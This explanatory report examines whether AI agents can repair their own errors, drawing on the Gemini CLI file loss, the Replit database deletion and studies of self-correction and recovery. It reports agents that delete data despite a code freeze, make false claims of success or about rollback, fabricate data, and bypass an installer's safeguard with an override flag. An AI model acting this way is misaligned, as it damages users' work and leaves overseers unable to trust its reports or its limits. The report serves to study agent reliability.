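# Whether AI agents can repair their own failures, and when recovery should come from outside

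## What remediation involves and who can do it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's order database. Because an agent's actions change files, accounts and messages, its mistakes remain after the conversation ends, and someone or something has to fix them. Remediation is all the work after an error: detecting it, stopping, diagnosing the cause, restoring what was lost, checking the result and resuming the task.

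The software engineer Jack Vanlightly wrote *Remediation* (July 2025) after two incidents in which agents destroyed users' data. He wrote that before building an agent, he would want to know whether each damaging action can be undone, how anyone would notice damage in an automated process, and whether the agent or something outside it should do the repair.

### The agent loop

Suppose a person has forty invoices in two folders and asks an agent to file them by year. Her request is the goal. The agent's command to list both folders is an action, and the file names that come back are an observation. The agent then creates a folder for 2025, moves a file there, reads the system's reply, and continues file by file until it reports that the work is complete.

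Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop compactly. The trace is the time-ordered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, and the next action is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and the trace:

a(t+1) ~ π( · | g, τ(t))

Here g is the goal, τ(t) is the trace up to step t, and π is the agent's policy, which consists of the model and any built-in retry and reflection routines.

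In practice, the model may not receive the whole trace. At each step it receives its context, the text that includes its own earlier actions and reasoning. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent System Operations* that many agent programs keep only a sliding window of recent text, so early instructions can drop out. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) note in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a tool failure reaches the model only as more text in its history.

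### Errors and failures

Suppose both folders contain a file named invoice-07.pdf. The agent moves one of them to the 2025 folder, then the other, and the second file overwrites the first without a warning. Thirty-nine invoices remain, but every command has reported success and nobody has noticed the loss.

Dependability engineering, the study of how computer systems go wrong and keep working, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the presumed cause of the error. Here, the missing invoice is an error, and the fault is the agent's practice of moving files without checking for duplicate names. The failure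 occurs when the agent hands over thirty-nine invoices as if they were forty.

Many errors never become failures, and remediation is most likely to work after an error occurs but before it causes a failure. Duan and colleagues give an example from a flight search. At step 3 the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's page at step 8 to resume the query. There can be a long delay between an error and its recognition, or between recognition and recovery.

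### Six steps and what each one needs

Detecting a failure requires a record of what happened and a standard to compare it with. Success codes are a poor standard. Wang and colleagues describe a scheduling agent whose user wants to keep her medical appointment until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, yet every tool call can return a success code. Finding the mistake requires comparing the order of the calls with the user's instruction. For the invoices, it is enough to count the files, since there were forty before and thirty-nine after. In both cases the detector needs only read permission, so detection is easy to hand to another person or program. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses short deterministic programs, one of which recomputes an agent's stated total from the tool results the agent received.

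Stopping an agent requires less information, since a suspicion is reason enough to pause, but it requires control over the running process, meaning the ability to refuse the next tool call, withdraw a credential or end the program. An agent can also stop itself if something in its context suggests a problem.

Diagnosis works backwards from the symptom and needs the trace. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a refund service rejects a request because a required field is missing. The trouble began when an agent checking the refund policy passed on the same information under another field name, though the agent that later sent the request looks responsible. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which a single failed step cascades until symptoms appear. The agent that made the error has an advantage in diagnosis because much of the trace is already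 in its context, but so is its own mistaken reasoning.

Restoration is the most demanding step. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a system exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and outsiders must not have seen the changed state or acted on it. A log entry showing that invoice-07.pdf was overwritten doesn't help unless it also includes the lost file's contents. A nightly backup includes them, but it may belong to an administrator whose password the agent does not have.

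Checking a correction requires a description of the correct result and a fresh reading of the system. Avižienis and colleagues recommend repeating the original verification after every correction, in case the correction did harm. Corrections can easily do harm by erasing later work. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a file, followed by a later edit to a different paragraph, and then restored an earlier saved copy. Restoring the copy erased the later edit in all four versions of the test file. A procedure that merged the changes kept the later edit in all four versions. When both edits were on the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged so that someone else could resolve the conflict.

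To resume a task, an agent needs an accurate account of the current state and the permissions that the original task required. *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes local defects, which call for a local repair, from changed prerequisites, which call for a revised plan and a new check of every result that depended on them. If the lost invoice has been restored under a new name, the agent can go on to the next file, but it has to start the filing again if the owner wanted the invoices by tax year all along.

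### Between self-recovery and external recovery

The six steps can be split between different parties. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, when a deterministic check flags a run, software rolls the run back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state, and the model tries again from there. In *Sentry* (2026), the original agent receives insights from earlier successful recoveries and continues its task, while a separate verifier judges whether the behaviour that triggered the repair has stopped.

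Self-recovery is at one end of this range. Duan and colleagues define it as an agent resolving an error through its own later reasoning and actions, without outside help, even if it never acknowledges the error. Recovery is external when something other than the failed agent does at least one of the deciding steps. At the other end, an administrator ends the program, restores the backup and files the invoices by hand.

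The label also depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. Avižienis and colleagues say that maintenance, unlike fault tolerance, involves an "external agent", such as a repairman, but that repair is itself fault tolerance in a larger system that includes the repairman. The same ambiguity affects AI agents. Woo and colleagues built a routine that adds a recovery note to the conversation after a failed tool call. They placed it in the inference engine, the software that runs the model, but acknowledge that the user's own program, or a gateway between the two, could make the same change to the text. A retry routine that ships with the agent counts as part of it under Duan and colleagues' definition, while the same code in a company's gateway would count as outside help. A claim that an agent "fixed it by itself" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which steps the agent performed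 and what software came bundled with it.

### Which errors need which repair

*Diagnosing with Insights* groups agents' failures by whether they appear in reasoning, control flow (such as continuing after the task is complete) or action. Grouping them by what would fix them is more useful for remediation.

Some tool faults are temporary, such as a web service returning code 503 because it is unavailable, and the remedy is to send the same request again. Woo and colleagues call such errors transient, but warn that an action may have taken effect even if the request timed out. An agent that resends a message after a timeout may therefore send it twice. To avoid this, *Work Agents* has the agent inspect the current state before deciding whether to keep, repair or retry an operation whose outcome is uncertain.

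When a tool call fails because of a wrong argument, the agent needs to correct the call before retrying it. For example, if an editing tool returns an error stating that the text to replace must not be empty, the agent has all the information it needs to try again. If a call is refused for lack of permission, repeating or rewording it won't help, so the agent should stop and tell the user. Woo and colleagues leave some other failures, including missing files, unclassified because the right response depends on the circumstances.

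All of these errors show up in the tool's reply, but a misunderstood task does not. Wang and colleagues describe an expenses agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, with every step in the record completing normally. The repair depends on what the company's policy means, so the missing information has to come from a person or a written rule. An agent has a false belief about the system when it acts on a statement in its context that does not match the machine's actual state. To correct the belief, the agent has to observe the system again and give the new observation more weight than its own earlier account. After a destructive action, an agent may know exactly what it did and still have nothing to restore from.

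### Reversible and irreversible effects

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, split an agent's state into two layers. One is its context, which software can always roll back by cutting off the later text. The other is the state of the outside world, which software can roll back only in part. Deleting the last ten steps from the agent's context does not bring back an invoice. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world, and Waghmare and Sufi use five, which add a class for damage that the agent cannot repair within its own powers:

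| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Act freely |
| Restorable | A saved state that the agent may write back and no outsider has seen | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
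| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | No recovery exists | Sending a message that its recipient has read | Never act alone |

The further action in the compensable class is a compensating action: it offsets an effect that nobody can undo.

Assigning actions to these classes is harder than it looks in the table. For example, whether text survives closing a browser tab depends on the browser and the type of text field. Waghmare and Sufi typed unsaved text into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore command. Text in a plain field came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor came back in none of them. Their labels for 536 tools are also only drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and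 his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 of 148 tools. He chose a more severe class for 67 of the other 73.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reversibility limits what any agent can later put right, however capable the model. A better planner cannot unsend an email, for example, but it can delay sending one. They list deferring irreversible steps and using tools that have an undo function among the few ways to reduce the harm.

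Wang and colleagues measured this limit in a small experiment. They built 32 tasks that resemble online services, such as refunds, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they planted a bad decision, for instance by making the agent select the wrong order, and every change to an order left a permanent audit record. With no intervention, 25% of runs ended in the correct state. When the agent could repair its work after a final check had reported a failure, 99% did. The share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50% in both conditions, because a repair after the last step could correct the order but came too late to prevent the change to the wrong one. When a monitor interrupted the agent during the run, that share rose to 87.5%. The researchers planted the faults themselves, and the monitor caught all 72 without a false alarm, so the faults were probably easy to spot. The results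 are therefore weak evidence of how often repairs succeed in ordinary use.

### Two meanings of trust

Vanlightly asks whether one can trust an agent to remediate its own actions. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. In their account, the fewer provisions one system makes for another's failures, the more it trusts that system, perhaps without anyone having thought about it. By that measure, a company that lets an agent work without backups or review trusts it a great deal.

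Such a company depends on the agent's ability to carry out the repair, given the information and permissions. It also depends on the agent's faithfulness, which means doing the repair it says it is doing and accurately reporting what it broke, what it fixed and what it could not fix. An agent that stops at a permission error and tells the user has repaired nothing, but its report is still useful. If an agent restores invoice-07.pdf and leaves the episode out of its summary, it has shown ability, but the owner will not know to look for other files with duplicate names.

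An agent can give a false report without intending to deceive. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, includes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files into a shared hub without documentation for the service. It tried the wrong interface, got an empty reply and reported success. In one of Vanlightly's two incidents, the agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the user tried one anyway and recovered his data.

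Tests have to measure an agent's ability separately from the faithfulness of its own report. *Agent-Diff* measures ability. It compares the system's records before and after the run, fails any run with a change the task does not account for, and leaves the agent's report out of the score. To measure faithfulness, a tester would have to compare that report with the same records.

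## How the fault that caused the damage can spoil the repair

Two incidents in July 2025 prompted Vanlightly's essay. In both, an agent destroyed data and then mishandled the recovery. Vanlightly concluded that the failures behind an agent's mistakes also corrupt its ability to fix them, though one of the cases supports this better than the other.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

Gemini CLI is a coding agent from Google that runs commands in the user's terminal. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, was trying it out on a Windows computer, using a folder of files from his earlier experiments with a rival agent. His post is no longer online, but ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* covers the case. Readers also quoted parts of the post in a Hacker News discussion, and frontpage has a copy of that discussion. The AI Incident Database's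 *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July and links to Gupta's bug report and a purported transcript.

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was running in. It proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files there, according to *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), a news report copied in the AI Incident Database.

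The first command, `mkdir`, should have created the new folder one level up. According to Gupta, it failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked.

The second command was `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder. If the destination is an existing folder, `move` puts the files inside it. If nothing with that name exists, `move` can treat the name as a new name for the file. According to Gupta, Windows did this to one file after another. If the folder held a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, a.txt would become a file called "anuraag_xyz project", b.txt would take the same name and overwrite it, and c.txt would then overwrite b.txt, leaving only the last file.

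The agent then listed the original folder, saw no files, and declared this stage complete. Gupta couldn't find the new folder on his desktop, so he asked the agent to reverse the operation. The agent tried to retrieve the files from the folder that had never existed. After several failed searches, it reported that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", that it had misread the moves as successful, and that the files were in an unknown location. It added that security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder.

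Parts of this account are uncertain. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows commands and that an AI system had helped him with the analysis. Several readers on Hacker News disputed that the files were overwritten. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto one file name and stops with an error. Another pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but the command output showed none. Nobody in the discussion established where the files went.

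Whatever the answer, the agent made a mistake in reasoning when it relied on the result of `mkdir` without a read-after-write check, which would have meant reading that result back first. It did list the original folder, but that check could not have exposed the problem, because the folder would be empty whether the files had all been moved or all been lost. The agent needed to look at the destination to tell which had happened.

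The agent then based its repair on the same false belief. To reverse a move, an agent has to know where the files are, and this agent's context still included its own report that it had put them in the new folder. It planned to reverse its original steps, starting from that folder, which did not exist.

The agent did correct its belief after the searches failed. If Gupta's explanation is right, the files were already gone by then, and even a repairer who had never held the mistaken belief could not have restored them without a backup. So the fault spoiled the diagnosis, but it may not have caused Gupta any loss beyond that from the original moves.

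One reader wondered whether `mkdir` had failed because the new folder lay outside the area where the agent had permission to work. If so, the same restriction caused the first error and blocked the search for the files. The guess does not explain how the files could have left their original folder.

### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, a platform where people build software by instructing an agent. NDTV describes the project as a 12-day experiment. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the live production database anyway. According to ITPro, the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies.

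The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes a description of the function, apparently from Replit's own documentation, according to which a rollback includes "any database changes". The correct information was therefore available in writing when the agent made its claim.

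In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, wrote that the agent had "hallucinated", meaning it had made a false statement with no basis. Replit's fix was to make the agent search the company's documentation before it answers such questions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced other changes, including automatically separating development databases from production databases and adding a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but cannot change the code.

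These remedies address different problems. Separating the databases keeps an agent away from live data, which would have helped even if the agent had known all the documentation. The documentation search corrects a false belief about the platform, but it would not have prevented the deletion. The agent seems to have deleted the data because it disregarded an instruction, and to have misjudged the recovery because it didn't know about a product feature. Replit is therefore good evidence that an agent can cause damage and also misjudge the recovery, but weaker evidence than Gemini CLI that one fault causes both the damage and the failed repair.

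The data was recoverable throughout, but the agent's false diagnosis would have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it and started again from nothing. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on reconstructing losses for insurers, concludes that investigators of such a case must work from logs, deployment history and the state of the database and its backups rather than the agent's own account.

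The agent's account of its motives deserves the same caution. Tom's Hardware reported that when Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Commenters on the Gemini case disagreed about whether such answers have any value. One said that a model asked to explain itself only imitates what a person might say. Another replied that the model can at least reread its context, which is often long and sometimes hidden from the user, and quickly produce a guess worth checking. Both can be right, because a model that rereads the record may find the failed command and still invent the motive.

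### The argument in premises

Vanlightly's conclusion can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. A repair needs a true picture of the system, sound judgement about what to do, and the right aim.
2. When an agent does damage, that is evidence that at least one of the three was faulty.
3. If the same agent carries out the repair, it brings the same picture, judgement and aim with it.

It follows that the agent's repair is more likely to fail than its record on other people's errors would suggest.

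*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists incidents in which agents damaged files. In one of them, Gemini CLI had a wrong idea of what some large files contained because it had read only part of them, and it wrote the fragments back over the originals. It then made the loss worse by trying to recover with `git checkout`, which can replace a file with its last committed version and discard any newer work.

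*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, describes a case of faulty judgement. A developer wanted passwordless login for an application. The agent made a configuration change that recreated the user pool, which stores the application's registered accounts, and the developer angrily told it that this had destroyed user data. The agent then proposed a change that would have deleted the pool again. It took a second complaint for the agent to write that it needed to stop touching that configuration. The developer reverted the code, recovered the state by hand and restricted the agent to planning.

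It is harder to tell from outside whether an agent has the wrong aim. Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports before the deletion. An agent that is in effect aiming for output that looks correct will repair a broken report by producing a more convincing one. But the same behaviour could come from poor judgement about how to fix a bug, and we can't tell from Lemkin's posts which it was.

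### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables both a system and its backup. Two pumps on the same power line will both stop in a power cut, however reliable each is. An agent's repair can fail in a similar way if the fault that caused the damage is still there.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them do damage, which makes 100 damaging actions. If 20% of repairs fail, 20 of those actions leave lasting damage, or 0.2% of the total. If 60% of repairs fail when the agent caused the fault itself, 60 actions leave lasting damage, or 0.6%. In symbols:

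P(lasting damage) = P(damage) × P(repair fails | damage)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the figure in the second place should be how often the agent fails to repair damage it has done itself. It would be a mistake to use its failure rate for repairs in general, say 20%.

The jump from 20% to 60% needs less than one might think. Let c be the share of damaging actions that come from a persistent fault, one that the agent carries into the repair and that always defeats it. All other repairs fail 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is then

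(1 − c) × 20% + c × 100% = 20% + 80% × c

which reaches 60% when c is one half. Such a fault can be rare in the agent's ordinary work and still lie behind half of the damage. Suppose it is present in only 5% of actions, and that 10% of those do damage, against about 0.53% of the rest. The 500 actions with the fault produce 50 damaging ones, and the 9,500 without it produce about 50 more. Before anything goes wrong, the chance that the agent has the fault is 5%. Once it has done damage, the chance is about 50%. This is what the second premise means by calling the error evidence.

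Repeated attempts help much less when the fault persists. The table assumes that every failed repair is noticed and does no further harm:

| Repair attempts | Lasting damage if no fault persists (c = 0) | Lasting damage if half the faults persist (c = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% of actions | 0.6% of actions |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.52% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.504% |

With a persistent fault behind half the damage, lasting damage never falls below 0.5%, however often the agent tries.

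The same model can be used to decide when to bring in an outside repairer. An outsider usually knows less about the task, so suppose it fails 30% of the time, whatever caused the damage. It then does better than the agent only if c is above 12.5%. Much of the disagreement about self-repair is in effect about how large c is.

### Where the argument is weak and where it is strong

The second premise is weak when the error was a matter of chance. Each action is a random draw, so an unlikely bad one is weak evidence about the next. A commenter on the Gemini case posted part of a transcript in which Claude set out to remove an unused function and deleted the whole file instead. Without any help from the user, it noticed the error, wrote "Oops! I made a mistake" and restored the file with an undo command. It did not have to change its aim or its understanding of the project. But the commenter added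 that the undo command was the wrong one for the purpose. It worked only because he had told the agent to save a version after every terminal command, so the latest version was intact.

The third premise is weak when new information reaches the agent between the error and the repair. The agent's context has grown since the mistake, and may now contain an error message, a failed test or a complaint from the user. If a command returns an error because a folder does not exist, the agent has what it needs to drop the belief that it created the folder. How often agents recover in this way has to be measured. Two notorious incidents cannot show it, because people write posts about agents that lose their data, and seldom about agents that mistype a path and correct it a second later.

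The argument is strongest when the agent also misreads the feedback. Gemini CLI took a failed `mkdir` for a success, and then took an empty folder for confirmation. More feedback of the same kind would not have helped, because the agent was fitting each new observation to what it already believed. In the user-pool case, a person gave blunt feedback, and the next proposal was still destructive. A model may also be too lenient when it reviews its own work. An attempted fix can also be the first cause of damage, as at the company PocketOS in April 2026, where a coding agent deleted a production database after encountering a credential mismatch.

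James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) reportedly describes a 1984 study of control-room crews by David Woods, a researcher on human error, in which outsiders with "fresh eyes" found the misdiagnoses. The account is second-hand, so it serves better as an illustration than as a measurement. It fits cases where a false belief persists, because a newcomer can read the same instruments without being committed to an explanation of them. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. A crew cannot erase what it believes, whereas a software operator can restart an agent with an empty context. But a second agent that receives the first one's full trace also receives its mistaken reasoning, so it may not see the problem afresh.

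Changing the repairer is therefore not enough to make a repair independent, because the new one can get the same wrong information from the tools around the model or from a shared record. The commenter who posted the transcript had seen coding tools that did not tell the model whether a command had failed, and others that cut off so much of the output that the rest was useless. A new model in the same tool would be just as badly informed. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes how a shared record can cause the same problem. In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database because it ran a command to destroy infrastructure using an out-of-date state file, the record of what was running. A person or a second agent who planned the repair from that file would have started with the same wrong information.

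## How often agents recover from their own errors

Researchers who measure self-correction began with something simpler than an agent, a model that looks over its own answer to a question.

### The self-correction loop

An agent corrects itself by acting, observing the result, criticising what it did and revising it. An agent that files invoices might move a file, list the destination folder, notice that a file is missing and look for it. The observation may contain information the agent lacked when it made the error. Without a new observation, the model criticises its work using the same knowledge that produced it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this intrinsic self-correction. They ask why a model that can correct an answer would not give the correct one first.

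Revision can do harm as well as good:

accuracy after = accuracy before + share of answers that go from wrong to right − share that go from right to wrong

Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade-school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again. In one version, the researchers followed some earlier studies and used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide without the key whether to change its answer.

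| Model and questions | First answer | Revision with the answer key | One round of revision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% |

With the answer key, the last term of the formula is zero because the model never gets a chance to change a right answer. Without the key, accuracy fell in all four cases. GPT-3.5 replaced so many right answers to the everyday questions with wrong ones that its accuracy halved.

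Huang and colleagues also compared critique with majority voting on the maths problems, using nine responses for each method. Copies of a model that debated their answers reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among separate answers reached 88.2%. An apparent gain from critique may therefore come from the extra attempts.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in only 52.87% of cases. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on the same judgement.

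The researchers then gave the location to PaLM 2, the model that had written the solutions, and had it continue from that step. In a task about tracking objects as they change places, this corrected 43.92% of the wrong answers but made 6.67% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step corrected only 20.39% of the wrong answers. Even with the location, the net effect depends on how often the model is already right. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model right half the time would rise to 68.6% accuracy, but one right 99% of the time would fall to 92.8%, because it has so many right answers that could be made wrong.

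Tool error messages often show an agent where its mistake is, so agents may do better than these early results suggest, except on errors that produce no message.

### Training and newer models

The older models may have rarely caught their own errors because their training data contained few examples of corrections. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites work by Tsui (2025) on a "blind spot", in which models correct errors in outside text but not the same errors in their own. Tsui traced the blind spot to this scarcity, and found that simply adding the word "Wait" led models to correct themselves more often. Kumar and colleagues have since trained models to correct themselves through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. Other researchers have taught self-correction to agents that operate graphical interfaces.

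Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the test without outside feedback on models from 2025 and 2026. The largest gains came on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on these puzzles on average, and raised Mistral Large's score from 34.6% to 65.0%. Gains on general reasoning were smaller and less consistent. On one set of multiple-choice problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right but 13.25% from right to wrong, so its score fell slightly.

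Gemini Pro, the strongest model tested, improved only a little on most tasks. Stav and colleagues suggest that it had little room to improve or was already correcting itself while reasoning towards its first answer. Reasoning models reason at length before they answer, so much of their self-correction may not be counted as revision. The study did not compare revision with a vote among several fresh answers, so it does not show whether revision is worth the extra computation.

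A strong model can also have a low correction rate because it makes few errors that are easy to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, fixed their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix.

Whether an agent recovers depends largely on whether the error is visible. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted faults in a chain of arithmetic steps that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to complete. When a tool failed, the agent did the calculation itself and recovered in all 30 runs. It never recovered when the fault was misleading text in its context, conflicting results from other agents, or a premature action. In those cases, retrying only reproduced the error. These extreme rates come from a very simple test. In a version of the task with a business setting,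 recovery from tool faults fell from 100% to 70%.

### Recovery in recorded runs

Duan and colleagues made the fullest count of unplanned errors, using ReInBench, a dataset they compiled from 1,259 recorded traces. In 986 traces, agents worked on a desktop computer, browsing, editing documents and spreadsheets, and moving between applications. In the other 273, an agent running GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites. Two language models independently labelled the errors, and three researchers then checked every label. Seeing the models' labels may have influenced the researchers. An error counted as recovered only if the trace showed that the obstacle was gone, so an agent's claim to have fixed it was not enough.

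The traces contained 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on Web tasks. The Web tasks used a different agent and model, and their records had no screenshots, so some recoveries may have left no evidence. The gap therefore doesn't show that errors are harder to recover from on websites.

The table gives results by model. Its last column, calculated from the dataset's totals, shows how many errors remained per 100 traces.

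| Model | Traces | Errors | Recovered | Unrecovered errors per 100 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (desktop) | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (desktop) | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 (desktop) | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| GPT-5 (Web) | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per trace as its predecessor and recovered from more of them. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, its recovery rate was still higher, at 64.4% compared with 43.8% for its predecessor. Kimi K2.5 recovered less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer errors unrepaired because it made fewer. The recovery rate alone does not show how many errors remain, which matters to an owner who cares about the state of her files.

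Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on Web tasks. Agents that noticed an error usually did so after about one step, and on desktop tasks 73.3% of the errors they noticed were resolved within two more steps. The slowest recoveries took 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the Web. These times cover only the errors that agents resolved, so an operator can't use them to decide how long to wait before giving up on an agent that is still stuck.

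In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error. Duan and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that has already identified which product fits the budget but keeps switching between two product pages. It eventually picks the right product and leaves the loop without diagnosing the error.

Agents also seemed to learn within a run. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but 47.5% of errors of other types. The team suggests that the agent reuses what worked the first time. But the agent had already fixed one error of the same type, so that type may just be easier to fix.

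### Why the link with task completion is a correlation

In ReInBench, 727 traces had at least one error and a usable record of the outcome. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none.

Runs with full recovery succeeded three times as often, but this doesn't show that recovery caused the difference. The runs were on different tasks, and an agent with an easy task is more likely both to fix its mistakes and to finish. The groups also differ in the number of errors. A run needs at least two errors to count as partly recovered, so runs with only one error all fall into the other groups. Partial recovery may look no better than none because those runs had more errors.

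Measuring the effect of recovery would take an experiment, such as saving the whole system when an error occurs, restarting it many times from that point, and removing the error in half of the copies. ReInBench does show that recovery doesn't guarantee success and isn't always needed, since 40% of the fully recovered runs still failed and about a fifth of the runs with no recovery succeeded.

The results may not apply to destructive actions either. Many of the errors were local, such as typing into the wrong field. An agent can retry after such an error in a few extra steps, but retrying won't restore a database it deleted without a backup. ReInBench's overall share of unrecovered errors, 48.3%, is also poorly suited to the earlier formula for lasting damage, because it mixes harmless errors with serious ones.

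Recovery rates also depend on the model. Most of the models date from 2025, and the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a reason to expect higher rates from their successors. Duan and colleagues also used the data to build ReCoF, which predicts whether an agent will resolve an error without help.

### Coding errors and failures outside the agent's control

Recovery rates are higher in a study of coding tasks by Snorkel AI. *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) covers about 4,000 errors by eight models in 1,805 runs. Successful and failed runs had similar numbers of errors, averaging 2.09 and 2.71, but the agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful runs and 73.5% in failed ones. Snorkel AI supplies datasets and test environments to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in recovery as a skill to train.

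Snorkel AI concludes that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates success from failure. The comparison is partly circular, since an unfixed error is often the reason a run fails. In addition, a language model assigned the labels, including whether each error was fatal and whether the agent recovered.

Recovery rates varied by type of error. Agents recovered from 85% of command-line mistakes, which made up 37% of all errors, but from only 35% of network errors. Both kinds can come with a clear error message, but an agent usually can't fix a network.

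*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can find another way to reach a goal when a tool is unavailable. It used 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. The researchers disabled a function the agent tried to use, told the agent that the function was unavailable, and left another solution open. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions correctly when nothing failed and 41.1% when it had to find another solution. GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 38.4%.

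Larger models scored better overall, but their scores fell about as much as smaller models' when a function failed. Agents most often struggled to find the right functions among thousands. Qwen 2.5's score fell very little when it had only three functions to choose from, so its trouble was more with searching than with accepting that the first plan had failed. Wang, Hager and colleagues also removed every correct solution to see whether agents would give up. Llama 3.3 often did, while Qwen 2.5 tended to keep trying until it ran out of turns. They did not run the full test on reasoning models, and all the models they used are now old, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

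### Recovering without losing the safeguards

Some of the recoveries that Snorkel AI counted are not ones a system's owner would want. In one type of error, an installer blocks changes to the operating system's own copy of Python to protect the system. Snorkel AI reports that agents recovered from this error 93% of the time, typically by repeating the command with `--break-system-packages`, which overrides the block.

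In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents lose a safeguard when the tool that provides it fails. They gave seven models twelve tasks with built-in safeguards, such as backing up a file before editing it or scanning a report for sensitive information before uploading it. In some runs, the safeguard's tool failed. An agent that can't scan a report can safely try again, use another scanner or stop. It may also upload the report without a scan, which finishes the task but loses the protection. The researchers judged each run by what happened to the files, uploads and database queries, and ignored the agent's own account.

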